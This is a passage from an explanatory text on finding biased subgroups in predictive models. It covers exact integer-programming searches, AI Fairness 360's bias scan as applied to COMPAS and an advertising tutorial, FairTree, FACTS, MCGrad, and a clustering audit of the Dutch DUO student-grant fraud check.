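It does affect whether a model passes a fixed limit. Suppose a lender accepts 2% of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 20% of applicants. The group's share times the gap in acceptance rates is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, so the model passes at γ = 0.005. The discrepancy is 0.004 / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.20, which is large. When acceptances are rare, an auditor who uses subgroup fairness needs a much smaller γ.

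Both measures ignore the direction of the gap. In the example, all four combinations of race and sex have a discrepancy of 0.5, so a program could just as well return Black men, whom the model favours. The auditor has to check the group's acceptance rate to see whether the model favours or disadvantages it.

### Finding the worst group exactly

Němeček and colleagues use *integer programming*, a method for optimisation problems that involve yes-or-no choices. Here, each choice is whether to include a condition, such as "female" or "aged 18 to 30", in the definition of a group. Constraints ensure that a person counts as a member only if they meet every included condition. The solver then searches for the combination of conditions with the largest discrepancy.

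The search doesn't have to check every group individually. If it can show that no group whose definition includes certain conditions could have a larger discrepancy than the largest found so far, it skips all of those groups. When it finishes, it has proved that no allowed group has a larger discrepancy than the one it found. In the worst case, this could still take exponential time, as the hardness results imply. Groups also had to contain at least ten people.

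The result also comes with a guarantee about people outside the data. For *d* yes-or-no attributes, and *N* people in the smaller of the accepted and refused samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

true discrepancy ≤ measured discrepancy + 4 × √[(2*d* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*N*)].

With ten attributes, an auditor needs about 78,000 accepted and 78,000 refused applicants to get a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. With 20 attributes, the auditor needs about 142,000 of each, although the number of groups rises from 59,048 to about 3.5 billion. The guarantee covers all the groups at once, so the auditor doesn't need a separate correction for searching so many. But few employers have that many applicants. With 1,000 people in each sample and ten attributes, the margin is 0.44, which is too wide to be much use.

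In practice the estimates settled with far fewer records than the formula requires. The tests used ten sets of American census data with four to 14 protected attributes. The five largest searches each had about 5.8 billion possible groups. One of these compared residents of Hawaii and Maine and had over 400,000 times as many groups as people in the data. With a limit of ten minutes per run, the solver found the worst group and proved it was the worst in all but 13 of roughly 250 runs. Two other rule-finding programs often returned groups with smaller discrepancies.

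These experiments tested the search and did not audit real decisions. In half of the datasets, the groups compared were the populations of two states. In the others, they were people with different recorded outcomes, such as incomes above and below $50,000.

### Exact search against regression

In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues compared integer programming with GerryFair, the regression-based software from Kearns and colleagues that AI Fairness 360 also includes. Both methods searched samples of 50,000 census records for groups defined by weighted sums. The integer programming solver consistently found groups with notably more unfairness, even when limited to five minutes. In some runs it started from GerryFair's answer, so it was unlikely to do worse, but the size of the improvement shows how much the regression had missed. A model that passes an audit with `rich_subgroup` may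 therefore still fail the definition that the metric is supposed to check.

The same paper uses the solver to train fair models. As in the game, the program adds a constraint only when it finds a group that the current model treats too unfairly. One dataset had 56 million possible combinations, but about ten constraints were enough on average, and no run in the study needed more than 47. The models' accuracy fell only modestly. The researchers also tested the models on records held back from training, which the 2018 experiments did not do. On those records, unfairness to combinations was usually somewhat above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

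Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.detect*, describe a free Python toolkit for the search. The user names the outcome column and the protected attributes. For the lender's 400 applicants, the call might be:

```
group, discrepancy = detect_and_score(
    csv_path="loans.csv", target_col="accepted",
    protected_list=["race", "sex"], method="MSD")
```

In an invented dataset from Matilla and colleagues, acceptance rates are equal across races and across age bands, but the program returns the group "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18" with a discrepancy of 0.111. The user can read this rule directly, an advantage over a weighted sum.

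The formula for the discrepancy compares a group's share of the accepted applicants with its share of the refused, although HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection*, the toolkit's documentation, describes the result as the largest gap in percentage points between a group and everyone else. In the example of 400 applicants, the discrepancy for Black women is 0.5, while their acceptance rate is 67 percentage points below everyone else's. An auditor who wants to report a gap in acceptance rates should take the group from the program but calculate the gap separately.

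The toolkit uses HiGHS, a free solver, while the published experiments used Gurobi, a commercial one, so large searches may take longer than in the papers. Like AI Fairness 360, the toolkit also removes incomplete rows before it starts.

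## Searching every recorded feature: the bias scan in AI Fairness 360

The searches in the previous section require an auditor to list the protected attributes. AI Fairness 360 also includes the *bias scan*, which needs no such list. Zhang and Neill (2017) introduced it in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*. It searches every feature in a table and returns the group whose outcomes differ most from the model's predictions. That group might be young women, but it could also be people with several late payments.

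### How many groups there are

In the bias scan, a group is defined by a list of allowed values for each feature. If a table has five age bands, the list for age might contain one band, two bands that aren't next to each other, or all five, in which case the group includes people of any age. Five values give 2^5 − 1 = 31 possible lists, since a list can't be empty. Four features of five values each define 31^4 = 923,521 groups, and a fifth such feature raises the number to about 29 million.

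A search that allowed only one value per feature, such as "aged 25 to 39", would have 6^4 − 1 = 1,295 groups to check. Allowing several values per feature lets the scan combine groups that share a problem but are each too small to stand out.

### The score of one group

The scan compares two explanations of a group's outcomes. In the first, the model's probabilities are correct. In the second, the model has the *odds* wrong by the same factor, *q*, for everyone in the group. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The score is

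score = the largest value, over all *q*, of [log(*q*) × Σ*y* − Σ log(1 − *p* + *q* × *p*)],

where *p* is a person's predicted probability, *y* is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, and both sums run over the group.

In the lending table, the scores were perfectly calibrated for men and for women. The model approved 4 of the 20 women under 25, who scored 0.9, and refused the other 16, who scored 0.3. These scores imply 4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.3 = 8.4 repayments. Suppose 12 of these younger women repaid, all four of the approved and eight of the refused. If 41 of the 46 approved older women and 7 of the 34 refused ones repaid, the totals for women still match the table, so an auditor who checked calibration by sex alone would find nothing wrong.

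For the women under 25, the expression in brackets is 12 × log(*q*) − 4 × log(0.1 + 0.9*q*) − 16 × log(0.7 + 0.3*q*):

| *q* | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.55 |
| 2.44 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 1.13 |

At *q* = 2.44, the probability of 0.3 becomes 0.51 and the probability of 0.9 becomes 0.96, which makes the expected number of repayments exactly 12. The group's score of 1.63 is a logarithm, so the observed outcomes are e^1.63, or about five, times as likely under the adjusted odds as under the model's own.

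The score grows with the size of the group. With 200 women in the same proportions, it would be 16.3, so a moderate error that affects many people can outrank a severe error that affects few.

### Searching one feature at a time

The scan fixes the lists for all features but one and finds the best list for the remaining feature in few attempts, without scoring all the candidates.

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everybody, and there are 100 people in each of four age bands. The numbers who repaid are 70 under 25, 55 aged 25 to 39, 45 aged 40 to 59, and 60 aged 60 or over. For any given *q*, the group's score is simply the sum of what each band contributes, so the best list contains every band with a positive contribution and no others. As *q* rises from 1, the bands drop out in order, those with the smallest error first. That leaves only three lists to score:

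| Age bands in the list | Repaid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 70 of 100 | 8.2 |
| Under 25, and 60 or over | 130 of 200 | 9.1 |
| Under 25, 25 to 39, and 60 or over | 185 of 300 | 8.2 |

The scan groups the youngest and oldest age bands together, which an auditor using a single age cut-off could not have done. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023), a later paper on the same kind of search, gives a general limit of 2*n* − 1 attempts for a feature with *n* values, instead of 2^*n* − 1. For ten values, that is 19 attempts instead of 1,023.

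The scan settles the features one at a time, in random order, and repeats the cycle until the score stops improving. Each step finds the best list for its feature, but the final group may not be the best overall. Suppose a model underestimates Black women and white men and overestimates everyone else by the same amount. If the scan starts with the whole table, the errors cancel for each sex and each race, so no change to a single feature helps. But if it starts with only women, it can find Black women as soon as it examines race.

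For this reason, the scan restarts several times from random lists and keeps the best result. More restarts make it less likely to miss the worst group, but unlike the integer programming search of Němeček and colleagues when that search finishes, the scan doesn't prove that no worse group exists.

### Simplicity and chance

The highest-scoring group is often complicated, because adding a condition can nearly always raise the score a little. Zhang and Neill therefore subtract a *complexity penalty* that grows with the number of values in each feature's list. A feature adds no penalty if its list contains only one value or all of them. With a high penalty, the scan is more likely to return "men under 25" than a group with five conditions and a slightly higher score before the penalty.

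The scan also has to allow for luck. If the auditor had named women under 25 in advance and the model's probabilities were right, 12 or more repayments would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Among a million candidates, some will look much worse than that by luck alone. Zhang and Neill deal with this by using a *parametric bootstrap*:

1. Assume that the model's probabilities are correct.
2. Draw a random outcome for each person with the predicted probability.
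3. Run the whole scan on these invented outcomes and record the highest score.
4. Repeat many times.
5. Count how often the invented data produce a score at least as high as the real one.

If the highest score in 20 of 1,000 simulations is at least as high as the one found in the real data, the p-value is 0.02. Every simulation repeats the entire search, so the comparison accounts for the number of groups searched.

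Zhang and Neill tested the scan on artificial data in which they had made a model wrong for 100 people. They compared it with a lasso regression that searched the model's errors for combinations of two to four feature values. The regression did better when all 100 people shared one combination of two or three values. When the errors were spread over several related combinations, the scan detected the problem about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%. They also ran the scan on half of each of several real datasets. The significant groups it found also had errors in the same direction in the other half, but the errors were smaller, as expected after picking the most extreme result.

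### What the scan found in COMPAS

Zhang and Neill scanned ProPublica's records of 6,172 defendants, with features for age, race, sex, previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and the COMPAS score. COMPAS rates risk from 1 to 10, so they first used a regression to turn each score into a probability of reoffending within two years. The first scans showed that this model gave too little weight to previous offences, so Zhang and Neill added them to the regression and scanned again.

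| Model | Group found | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score only | More than five previous offences | 1,215 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| COMPAS score only | No previous offences | 2,085 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS score and previous offences | Men under 25 | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| COMPAS score and previous offences | Women charged with misdemeanours who scored 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

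The p-value was below 0.005 for the young men and 0.035 for the women. The model predicted that about 77 of the 202 women would reoffend, and about 42 did. The gap is larger for the women, but the young men have the higher score, 24.5 against 16.0, because there are more than five times as many of them.

The women's group is oddly defined, because there is no obvious reason why a model's predictions would be too high for women who scored 3 or 6 but not for those who scored 4 or 5. The bootstrap suggests that something is wrong with the predictions for these women, but not that the scan has defined the group correctly. A court that wanted to act on the finding should first use new data to check the predictions for all women charged with misdemeanours.

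The last two rows also describe the researchers' improved regression, so 0.38 is not a risk estimate that COMPAS itself gave anybody.

Zhang and Neill report no significant bias along racial lines, but without the complexity penalty, the definitions of both later groups included race. Removing race and one other feature from each definition lowered the young men's score from 28.6 to 24.5 and the women's from 17.0 to 16.0. Race therefore helped describe where the model was wrong, but not enough to justify a more complicated group.

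### Why this doesn't contradict ProPublica

ProPublica compared error rates between Black and white defendants, whereas the bias scan compares a group's predicted rate with its observed rate. Zhang and Neill call a gap between the two *predictive bias* and distinguish it from *predictive fairness*, which compares predictions between groups such as races or sexes.

A model can pass one test and fail the other. In the lending table, the scan gives women as a whole a score of zero because the model is calibrated for them, and running the scan longer would not make it report them as a badly predicted group. But the model rejects creditworthy women at twice the rate of creditworthy men.

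The scan therefore comes close to checking calibration, the property COMPAS's defenders cited in the original dispute. Because the regression learned its probabilities from the same defendants, the scan mainly tests whether race adds anything to the prediction once the score is known. Even if it adds nothing, false positive rates can differ greatly between racial groups, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies when base rates differ.

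### Groups that no law protects

The scan treats every feature alike, so it can return a group that has nothing to do with discrimination. In public data on credit delinquency, Zhang and Neill found 825 borrowers whose risk a lasso regression overestimated. These borrowers were using more than 15% of their credit limit and had made payments one month, two months, and three or more months late on separate occasions. The model predicted that 90% of them would become seriously delinquent, but 79% did.

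With the error, these borrowers took up 470 of the 496 places in the riskiest 1% of customers. When the researchers corrected the group's odds, that number fell to 286. A lender would want to fix the error, but it is hard to call it unfair, since even the corrected risk was very high.

### IBM's advertising tutorial

AIF360's advertising tutorial shows how to use a group found by the scan in an ordinary audit. It uses synthetic records of 1,443,140 people who saw an advertisement. Of these, 2,374 clicked on it, and a model predicted 2,367 clicks. The totals are close because the tutorial set the threshold, about 0.365, to make them match.

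The tutorial scans nine features, including age, income, religion and home ownership, for a group with too many predicted clicks. It finds 153,883 people who live in an urban or unknown area, have an income that is unknown or above $100,000, and don't own their homes. The model predicted 1,907 clicks from this group, but only 281 people clicked.

For simplicity, the tutorial then drops the conditions on area and income and compares everyone who doesn't own a home with everyone who does.

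| | People | Real clicks | Predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not homeowners | 174,654 | 332 | 1,944 |
| Homeowners | 1,268,486 | 2,042 | 423 |

The model predicts too many clicks for people who don't own homes. Because a click counts as the favourable outcome, these people become the *privileged* group and homeowners become the unprivileged one. This reverses the usual meaning of the words, and the tutorial warns that "privileged" here doesn't indicate social advantage. An auditor who assumed that a scan always returns the group the model disadvantages would swap the two labels.

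Once the groups are chosen, the tutorial computes the disparate impact ratio as in any other audit. The homeowners' rate is 0.8469 times the other group's for real clicks and 0.0300 times for predicted clicks. The tutorial then applies reject option classification, which changes decisions near the threshold according to group. This raises the ratio for predicted clicks to 1.0690 in the part of the data used to tune the method.

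The mitigation method doesn't account for all of that improvement, because the threshold also fell from 0.365 to 0.01 between the two measurements. The model also isn't very useful at the new threshold. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, is 0.5561 before mitigation, and random guessing would score 0.5.

The tutorial also gives the scan the model's yes-or-no predictions instead of its probabilities, which are in the same table. When every *p* is 0 or 1, the score formula for the group becomes (281 − 1,907) × log(*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. In effect, the scan then looks for the group whose predicted clicks most exceed its real clicks. It still finds a real problem here, but the score no longer measures the strength of the evidence. Auditors who adapt the code can avoid this by passing in the probabilities.

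### What the user still supplies

The scan has no argument for privileged or unprivileged groups. For the lender, a call in the newer interface might be:

```
MDSS_bias_scan(applicants[["sex", "age_band"]],
               y_true=repaid, y_pred=probability,
               overpredicted=False)
```

"MDSS" stands for multi-dimensional subset scan, the general method behind the bias scan. According to AIF360's reference page for the function, the main choices are these:

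| Setting | What the user decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `X`, the first argument | Which features to search | None |
| `y_true` | Which outcomes count as true | None |
| `y_pred` | Which predictions to test | The average outcome, for everybody |
| `overpredicted` | Whether to look for predictions that are too high or too low | Too high |
| `scoring` | Which formula to use, for instance for amounts instead of yes-or-no outcomes | The yes-or-no formula above |
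| `penalty` | How strongly to prefer simple groups | 10^−17, which is practically nothing |
| `num_iters` | How many times to restart the search | 10 |

The default direction matters most. By default, the scan looks for people whose chance of the outcome the model overestimates. If the outcome is repayment, an overestimate favours the applicant, and the scan would not return the women under 25 in the example, because the model underestimates them. The default does find the people the model harms when the outcome is reoffending, since an overestimate then counts against the defendant. An auditor who isn't sure which direction to use should run the scan in both.

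Without `y_pred`, the function compares each group's outcomes with the overall average, so the scan shows where recorded outcomes differ rather than where a model is wrong.

The user also controls what the scan can find by choosing which features it searches. If it searches only protected attributes, it can't return a group defined by late payments, which may suit an auditor interested only in discrimination.

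Numeric features such as age and income must be divided into bands before the scan starts, so badly placed boundaries can obscure a disparity, as they can in Aequitas.

The function has no setting for the bootstrap, so an auditor who wants a p-value has to write the simulation. AIF360's list of functions does include a metric that scores a group named in advance. An auditor can use it to compare a suspected group with the one the scan finds.

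### Conditional Bias Scan

The bias scan cannot directly test whether people in a protected group fare worse than similar people outside it, which is the question in most discrimination cases. Boxer and colleagues developed *Conditional Bias Scan* to test this. The user names a protected class, such as Black defendants, and the program searches for the subgroup that differs most from its counterpart outside the class. For example, it compares Black women with non-Black women, or young Black men with young non-Black men.

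The program works in four steps:

1. The user chooses a fairness definition, such as equal false positive rates.
2. A model trained only on people outside the class estimates what would have happened to each member if membership made no difference.
3. The scan searches feature by feature for the members whose results differ most from these estimates.
4. A permutation test, which repeats the search on data with no real difference, checks whether the best score could be due to chance.

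In the second step, people outside the class count for more if their other characteristics resemble those of its members. Someone with a 75% estimated probability of belonging to the class gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and someone with a 25% probability gets a weight of one third. The result is only as reliable as these estimates, and Boxer and colleagues advise users to check them.

For COMPAS, they counted scores of 5 or more as high-risk and found these false positive rates:

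| | Black defendants | Other defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.20 | 22 points |
| Men only | 0.44 | 0.19 | 25 points |

The scan identified Black men, and the difference was statistically significant. The equivalent scans for calibration found no significant bias against any subgroup of Black defendants. The same program can reproduce either side's finding in the COMPAS dispute, depending on which definition of fairness the user selects.

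The narrower group adds only three percentage points to a gap that a simple audit by race would already show. More surprisingly, COMPAS looked well calibrated for younger and older defendants overall, but among men with at most five previous offences, those aged 25 or over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores. An auditor who compared only the two age groups would have missed this difference.

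Boxer and colleagues also planted known biases in 100 partly artificial datasets. Their scans identified the affected people more accurately than Kearns and colleagues' auditor, though the auditor did about as well in one test where the bias affected the whole protected class. In another test, they planted no bias but gave one subgroup a higher base rate, with well-calibrated predictions. The scans for error rates still flagged that subgroup. A significant result from such a scan can therefore reflect different base rates, which may also explain part of the gap for Black men.

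### FairTree and the problem of bins

Every method so far in this section needs ages grouped into bands. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique from educational testing that can use exact ages. *FairTree* is unrelated to the fairness tree in Aequitas.

To test age, the program puts people in order from youngest to oldest and calculates each person's error, the prediction minus the true outcome. It subtracts the average error from each one and keeps a running total. If errors have nothing to do with age, the total stays close to zero. If the model overestimates young people, the total climbs through the young and falls back afterwards, and its peak marks the age at which the model's behaviour changes. The test statistic is

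the largest absolute running total / (σ × √*n*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and *n* is the number of people. A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a quarter of the people are young, the model overestimates them by 0.3 on average, its average error for everyone else is zero, and σ is 0.5. The overall average error is 0.075, so each young person adds 0.3 − 0.075 = 0.225 to the total on average. With 400 people, the peak is 100 × 0.225 = 22.5 and the statistic is 22.5 / (0.5 × 20) = 2.25, which is significant. With 100 people, the same pattern gives a statistic of 5.625 / (0.5 × 10) = 1.125, which is not significant.

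The program runs a similar test on the squared errors to find groups for whom the model is inconsistent, even if it is right on average. It then splits the data at the strongest break and repeats the tests in each part, correcting for the number of features.

Debelak used simulated data to compare two versions with SliceLine, an earlier program that searches for groups with large errors. The version based on running totals did best. With 500 people and a moderate bias in one of two equal groups, it detected the bias 93.5% of the time and raised false alarms in about 3% of unbiased datasets. On the same data, SliceLine found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it detected the bias 34% of the time but raised false alarms in 26% of unbiased datasets.

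FairTree had more trouble when two features were related. In one simulation, a model marked down essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected a problem, but in about a third of cases it didn't identify the topic as the only cause.

A test on census data shows how bins can mislead a search. Debelak trained a model to predict incomes and then added an error of 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25. FairTree detected the change in age when it had exact ages. When it had only ten-year bands, it put the break at 35, because the bands mixed people with and without the added error. SliceLine, which also used the bands, returned men rather than an age group. The error was large and artificial, so the test does not show how often bins mislead a search.

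FairTree can miss bias that appears only in combinations of features, because it splits gradually. It begins by testing one feature at a time and stops if it finds nothing. For example, a model that accepts only Black men and white women may show no difference by sex or race alone, so FairTree would never test the combinations. The bias scan's random restarts give it a better chance of finding such a pattern.

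### FACTS: who could reverse a refusal

The other detector in AI Fairness 360, FACTS, looks at what refused people would have to change to get a different decision. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) call this *recourse* in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*. Two groups might have the same approval rate, while refused people in one need a small pay rise and those in the other need a new profession.

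The user must supply a trained model and name a protected attribute, according to AIF360's page for the function. FACTS then searches the other features for subgroups in which recourse is unequal between the protected groups, for instance between men and women with a certain level of education. The user doesn't have to specify that level. By default, the search covers only combinations of features with a frequency of at least 10%, so it can overlook small subgroups.

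The user also has to choose how to measure unequal recourse, and the choice can reverse the result. In an example by Kavouras and colleagues, a company's model turns down ten employees for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The second group is worse off by average cost of recourse, at 2.2 compared with 2.0 for the first, but only because one of its members has a cost of 6. If the company regards any cost above 2 as unrealistic, the first group is worse off, because 60% of its members can obtain a promotion, compared with 80% of the second.

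Some of the measures require the user to rate how difficult each change is, for example by deciding how many hours of training are equivalent to a new client. Others avoid this by counting how many people a given change would help. The user can also tell the program which features people may change, so that it doesn't give useless advice such as becoming younger or getting divorced.

### MCGrad: correcting groups without naming them

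Meta uses a related method, *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), in hundreds of its own models, mainly to make predictions more accurate. MCGrad aims for *multicalibration*, which means that scores are calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. It needs only the features (such as age and country), the model's scores and the true outcomes, whereas earlier methods also needed a list of groups such as "adults in the US".

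The program trains a series of small decision trees on the features and the original score to correct scores that are too high or too low for people with certain characteristics. Correcting the scores for one group can make those for another less accurate, so the program repeats the process with the corrected scores until predictions on separate data no longer improve. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

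On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the largest calibration error across a wide range of groups by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the next best method. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, its average reduction was 54%, compared with 51% for a rival method that was given the list, so MCGrad lost little by working without the list. In live tests at Meta, it outperformed the company's previous calibration method on 24 of 27 models.

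MCGrad would help an auditor less than these results suggest, because it outputs new scores without naming a group. The auditor would have to compare the scores before and after to learn whom the old model had underestimated. By default, each branch of a tree must also end in at least 160 records, so the 20 women under 25 in the lending example could not get their own correction.

The methods in this section all do without a full list of groups, but each needs something else from the user:

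| Method | What the user must name | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Bias scan | Features in bands, a direction | The group with the worst predictions |
| Conditional Bias Scan | A protected class, features in bands, a fairness definition | The part of that class that differs most from similar people |
| FairTree | Features, with or without bands | A tree that shows where errors change |
| FACTS | A protected attribute, a trained model, a measure of recourse | Subgroups with unequal recourse |
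| MCGrad | Features | Corrected scores |

### Does AI Fairness 360 discover hidden groups?

Some researchers seem unaware that the toolkit can search for groups. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) propose a method for auditing software that analyses faces. They compare their method with earlier work in a table, which lists AI Fairness 360 as having no "hidden subgroup discovery".

The toolkit's documentation contradicts this. Its current reference has a section of "bias detection methods" that lists both the bias scan and FACTS. The documentation for version 0.5.0 already included the scan, describing it as a search for "the highest scoring subset of records" (AIF360). The advertising tutorial contains output from June 2022, four years before the CIFA paper. Aslam and colleagues cite the original AI Fairness 360 paper, which describes the 2018 release, and their table is a fair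 description of that version.

CIFA's discoveries also depend on recorded features. It combines attributes such as race and age with conditions such as lighting and image quality, calculates the model's accuracy for every combination that has enough images, and ranks the combinations by accuracy. Some of these features are labels from the datasets, and others are measurements, such as brightness, that the researchers divided into low, medium and high. An auditor could put the same features into the bias scan, but it would rank groups by how far predictions depart from outcomes, not by accuracy.

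The combinations revealed large differences. One model identified gender correctly in 92.34% of images in the UTKFace dataset, but in only 65.91% of images from its worst group, a gap of 26.43 percentage points. That group may have as few as 44 images, the smallest number that gives 65.91% (29 correct), and at that size the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The true gap is probably still large, but 26 points is likely an overestimate because this was the worst result among many combinations.

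## Clustering when protected attributes are not recorded

If no column records where people's families come from, the bias scan can't return "people with a migration background". It might still return people who share another trait, such as a type of school, and an auditor could then ask who they are. Researchers tried this on a Dutch fraud check that discriminated for more than a decade without using data on anyone's origin.

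### A fraud check on student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*, and some students claim it while secretly living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays the grants, used a scoring rule to help decide whom to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the rule in full:

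risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment).

The education factor ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students on the most basic vocational courses. Students got more points if they were younger and lived closer to their parents. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students of 21 or over, depending on the ages in their records. Without this adjustment, an 18-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived 500 metres from home scored 1.2 × 100 = 120, and a 22-year-old university student who lived 100 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high-risk. Its staff then reviewed the students by hand and chose whom to visit.

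The rule scored more than 350,000 students. It didn't use ethnicity or country of birth, and DUO didn't collect that information because of the GDPR, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. Journalists investigating the checks revealed the problem in 2023. Of the students who fought DUO in court, 97% had a migration background. On 1 March 2024 the government apologised for *indirect discrimination*, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage.

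DUO selected almost 25,000 students for home visits between 2012 and 2023, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Studiefinanciering* (2026). About 10,000 of them had to pay a fine, return grant money or both. The government is reversing all these penalties, which it estimated in 2024 would cost €61 million. In April 2026 it also accepted liability for the harm, and it is offering €2,000 plus interest to each person it penalised and €500 to each of about 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty. It expects this second scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to last until 2030. Some of the money will go to people who did cheat, because the government assumes that DUO obtained the evidence unlawfully in every case.

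### What the national statistics showed

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, knows where students and their parents were born. In May 2024 it gave figures for groups of students, though not for individuals, to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to compare students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe, or with a parent who was) with students of Dutch origin:

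| What happened to students in 2014 | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The rule labelled them high-risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Most of the disparity arose after the scoring. Among students labelled high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but noted that their instructions could have had this effect, for example by excluding student housing from visits. It couldn't establish whether misuse was more common in one group, because DUO's random checks had covered too few students.

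This was an ordinary group audit, but it used data that few organisations could get. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, then tested whether a program without those data would have led an auditor to the same students.

### How the clustering works

The program uses *hierarchical bias-aware clustering* (HBAC), which Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published in 2021 for recommendation systems. A *cluster* is a set of people with similar recorded features. The user supplies the features and a *bias metric*, a number for each person, such as 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for any other. The program then works as follows:

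1. Put everybody in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the metric varies most, as measured by its standard deviation, ignoring any cluster chosen before.
3. Divide it into two parts, each made up of people with similar features.
4. Keep the division if both parts reach a minimum size.
5. Return to step 2, up to a set number of times.

Step 4 of the published pseudocode has a second condition, that at least one part must have an average metric no lower than the original cluster's. This condition has no effect, because the original cluster's average always lies between the averages of the two parts.

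For features that are categories, step 3 uses *k-modes*. Each part has a centre, made up of the most common value of each feature in that part. The program assigns each person to the centre that differs from them in the fewest features, recalculates the centres, and repeats this until nobody moves. For numerical features it uses *k-means*, in which the centres are averages.

The program uses the bias metric to choose which cluster to divide, but only the features to decide where to divide it. The bias scan and FairTree, by contrast, use the model's errors to choose a group's boundaries.

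Algorithm Audit offers the tool as a free Python package and as a web application for people who don't write code. Users should check whether high or low values of the metric are bad. On the package's page, *unsupervised bias detection*, low values are bad and a harmful decision is coded as 0, while Holstege and colleagues treat high values as bad. Someone who mixed up the two conventions would report the best-treated cluster as the worst.

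### Two splits by hand

Consider 20 invented students, scored with DUO's real rule and no adjustment. Those with 60 points or more are high-risk.

| Education | Age | Distance from parents | Students | Score | After first split | After second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational | 19–20 | up to 1 km | 4 | 105 | A | A1 |
| Vocational | 23–24 | up to 1 km | 1 | 83 | A | A1 |
| University | 19–20 | up to 1 km | 1 | 76 | A | A1 |
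| Vocational | 19–20 | 20–50 km | 3 | 28 | A | A2 |
| University | 23–24 | up to 1 km | 1 | 60 | B | B |
| University | 19–20 | 20–50 km | 3 | 20 | B | B |
| University | 23–24 | 20–50 km | 7 | 12 | B | B |

Suppose the program takes the two most common kinds of student as its first centres, younger vocational students near home and older university students far away. These differ in all three features, so every other student joins the centre that shares two of their features. Cluster A gets nine students, six of whom are high-risk (67%), and cluster B gets 11, one of whom is high-risk (9%). The most common values in each cluster still match its centre, so no student moves.

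The standard deviation of the high-risk label is 0.47 in A and 0.29 in B, so the program divides A next. The two most common kinds of student in A differ only in distance. The other two students in A both live near home, so they join the four younger vocational students who also live near home. Cluster A1 now has six students, all high-risk, and A2 has three, none high-risk.

In these data, every student who lives within 1 km of their parents is labelled high-risk, and nobody else is. An auditor would see that the worst cluster consists mainly of young vocational students who live near their parents, but education and age appear in that description only because they tend to go with distance. The clustering also put one high-risk student in cluster B. Slicing by distance in the What-If Tool would have shown the pattern more clearly, with high-risk rates of 100% and 0%.

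The program can also assign people who weren't in the original data to the cluster with the nearest centre. For example, a 20-year-old university student who lives 500 metres from home differs from the centre of A1 in one feature and from each of the other two centres in two, so the student joins A1.

### Testing the clusters

Holstege and colleagues added this way of placing new people because it allows a fairer test. They build the clusters on 80% of the data, assign the remaining 20% to them, and compare each cluster with everybody outside it. They also apply a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With three clusters and a level of 5%, each cluster is tested at about 1.7%.

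They tested these precautions on simulated data with 1,000 people, two features and five underlying groups, and ran each simulation 1,000 times. In one version, the metric had the same average in all five groups, so any bias the program reported was a false alarm.

- In the data used for clustering, the clusters still had substantially different averages. In the held-out data, these differences disappeared.
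- Without the Bonferroni correction, the program raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5%, even in held-out data. With five independent tests, the expected rate would be 23%. The correction brought the rate down to 5% or less, but it also made the program less likely to detect real differences.

The simulations revealed a third problem, which the first two precautions don't solve. The researchers trained a model to predict coin flips. It picked up chance patterns in the features, so its predictions differed between clusters and an ordinary test often reported bias. A permutation test, in this case on shuffled outcomes, avoided these false alarms. The ordinary test rarely raised false alarms when the metric was the model's accuracy instead of its predictions.

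These simulations were simple, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge, and don't show how the program performs with many features or few people.

### What the program found in DUO's records

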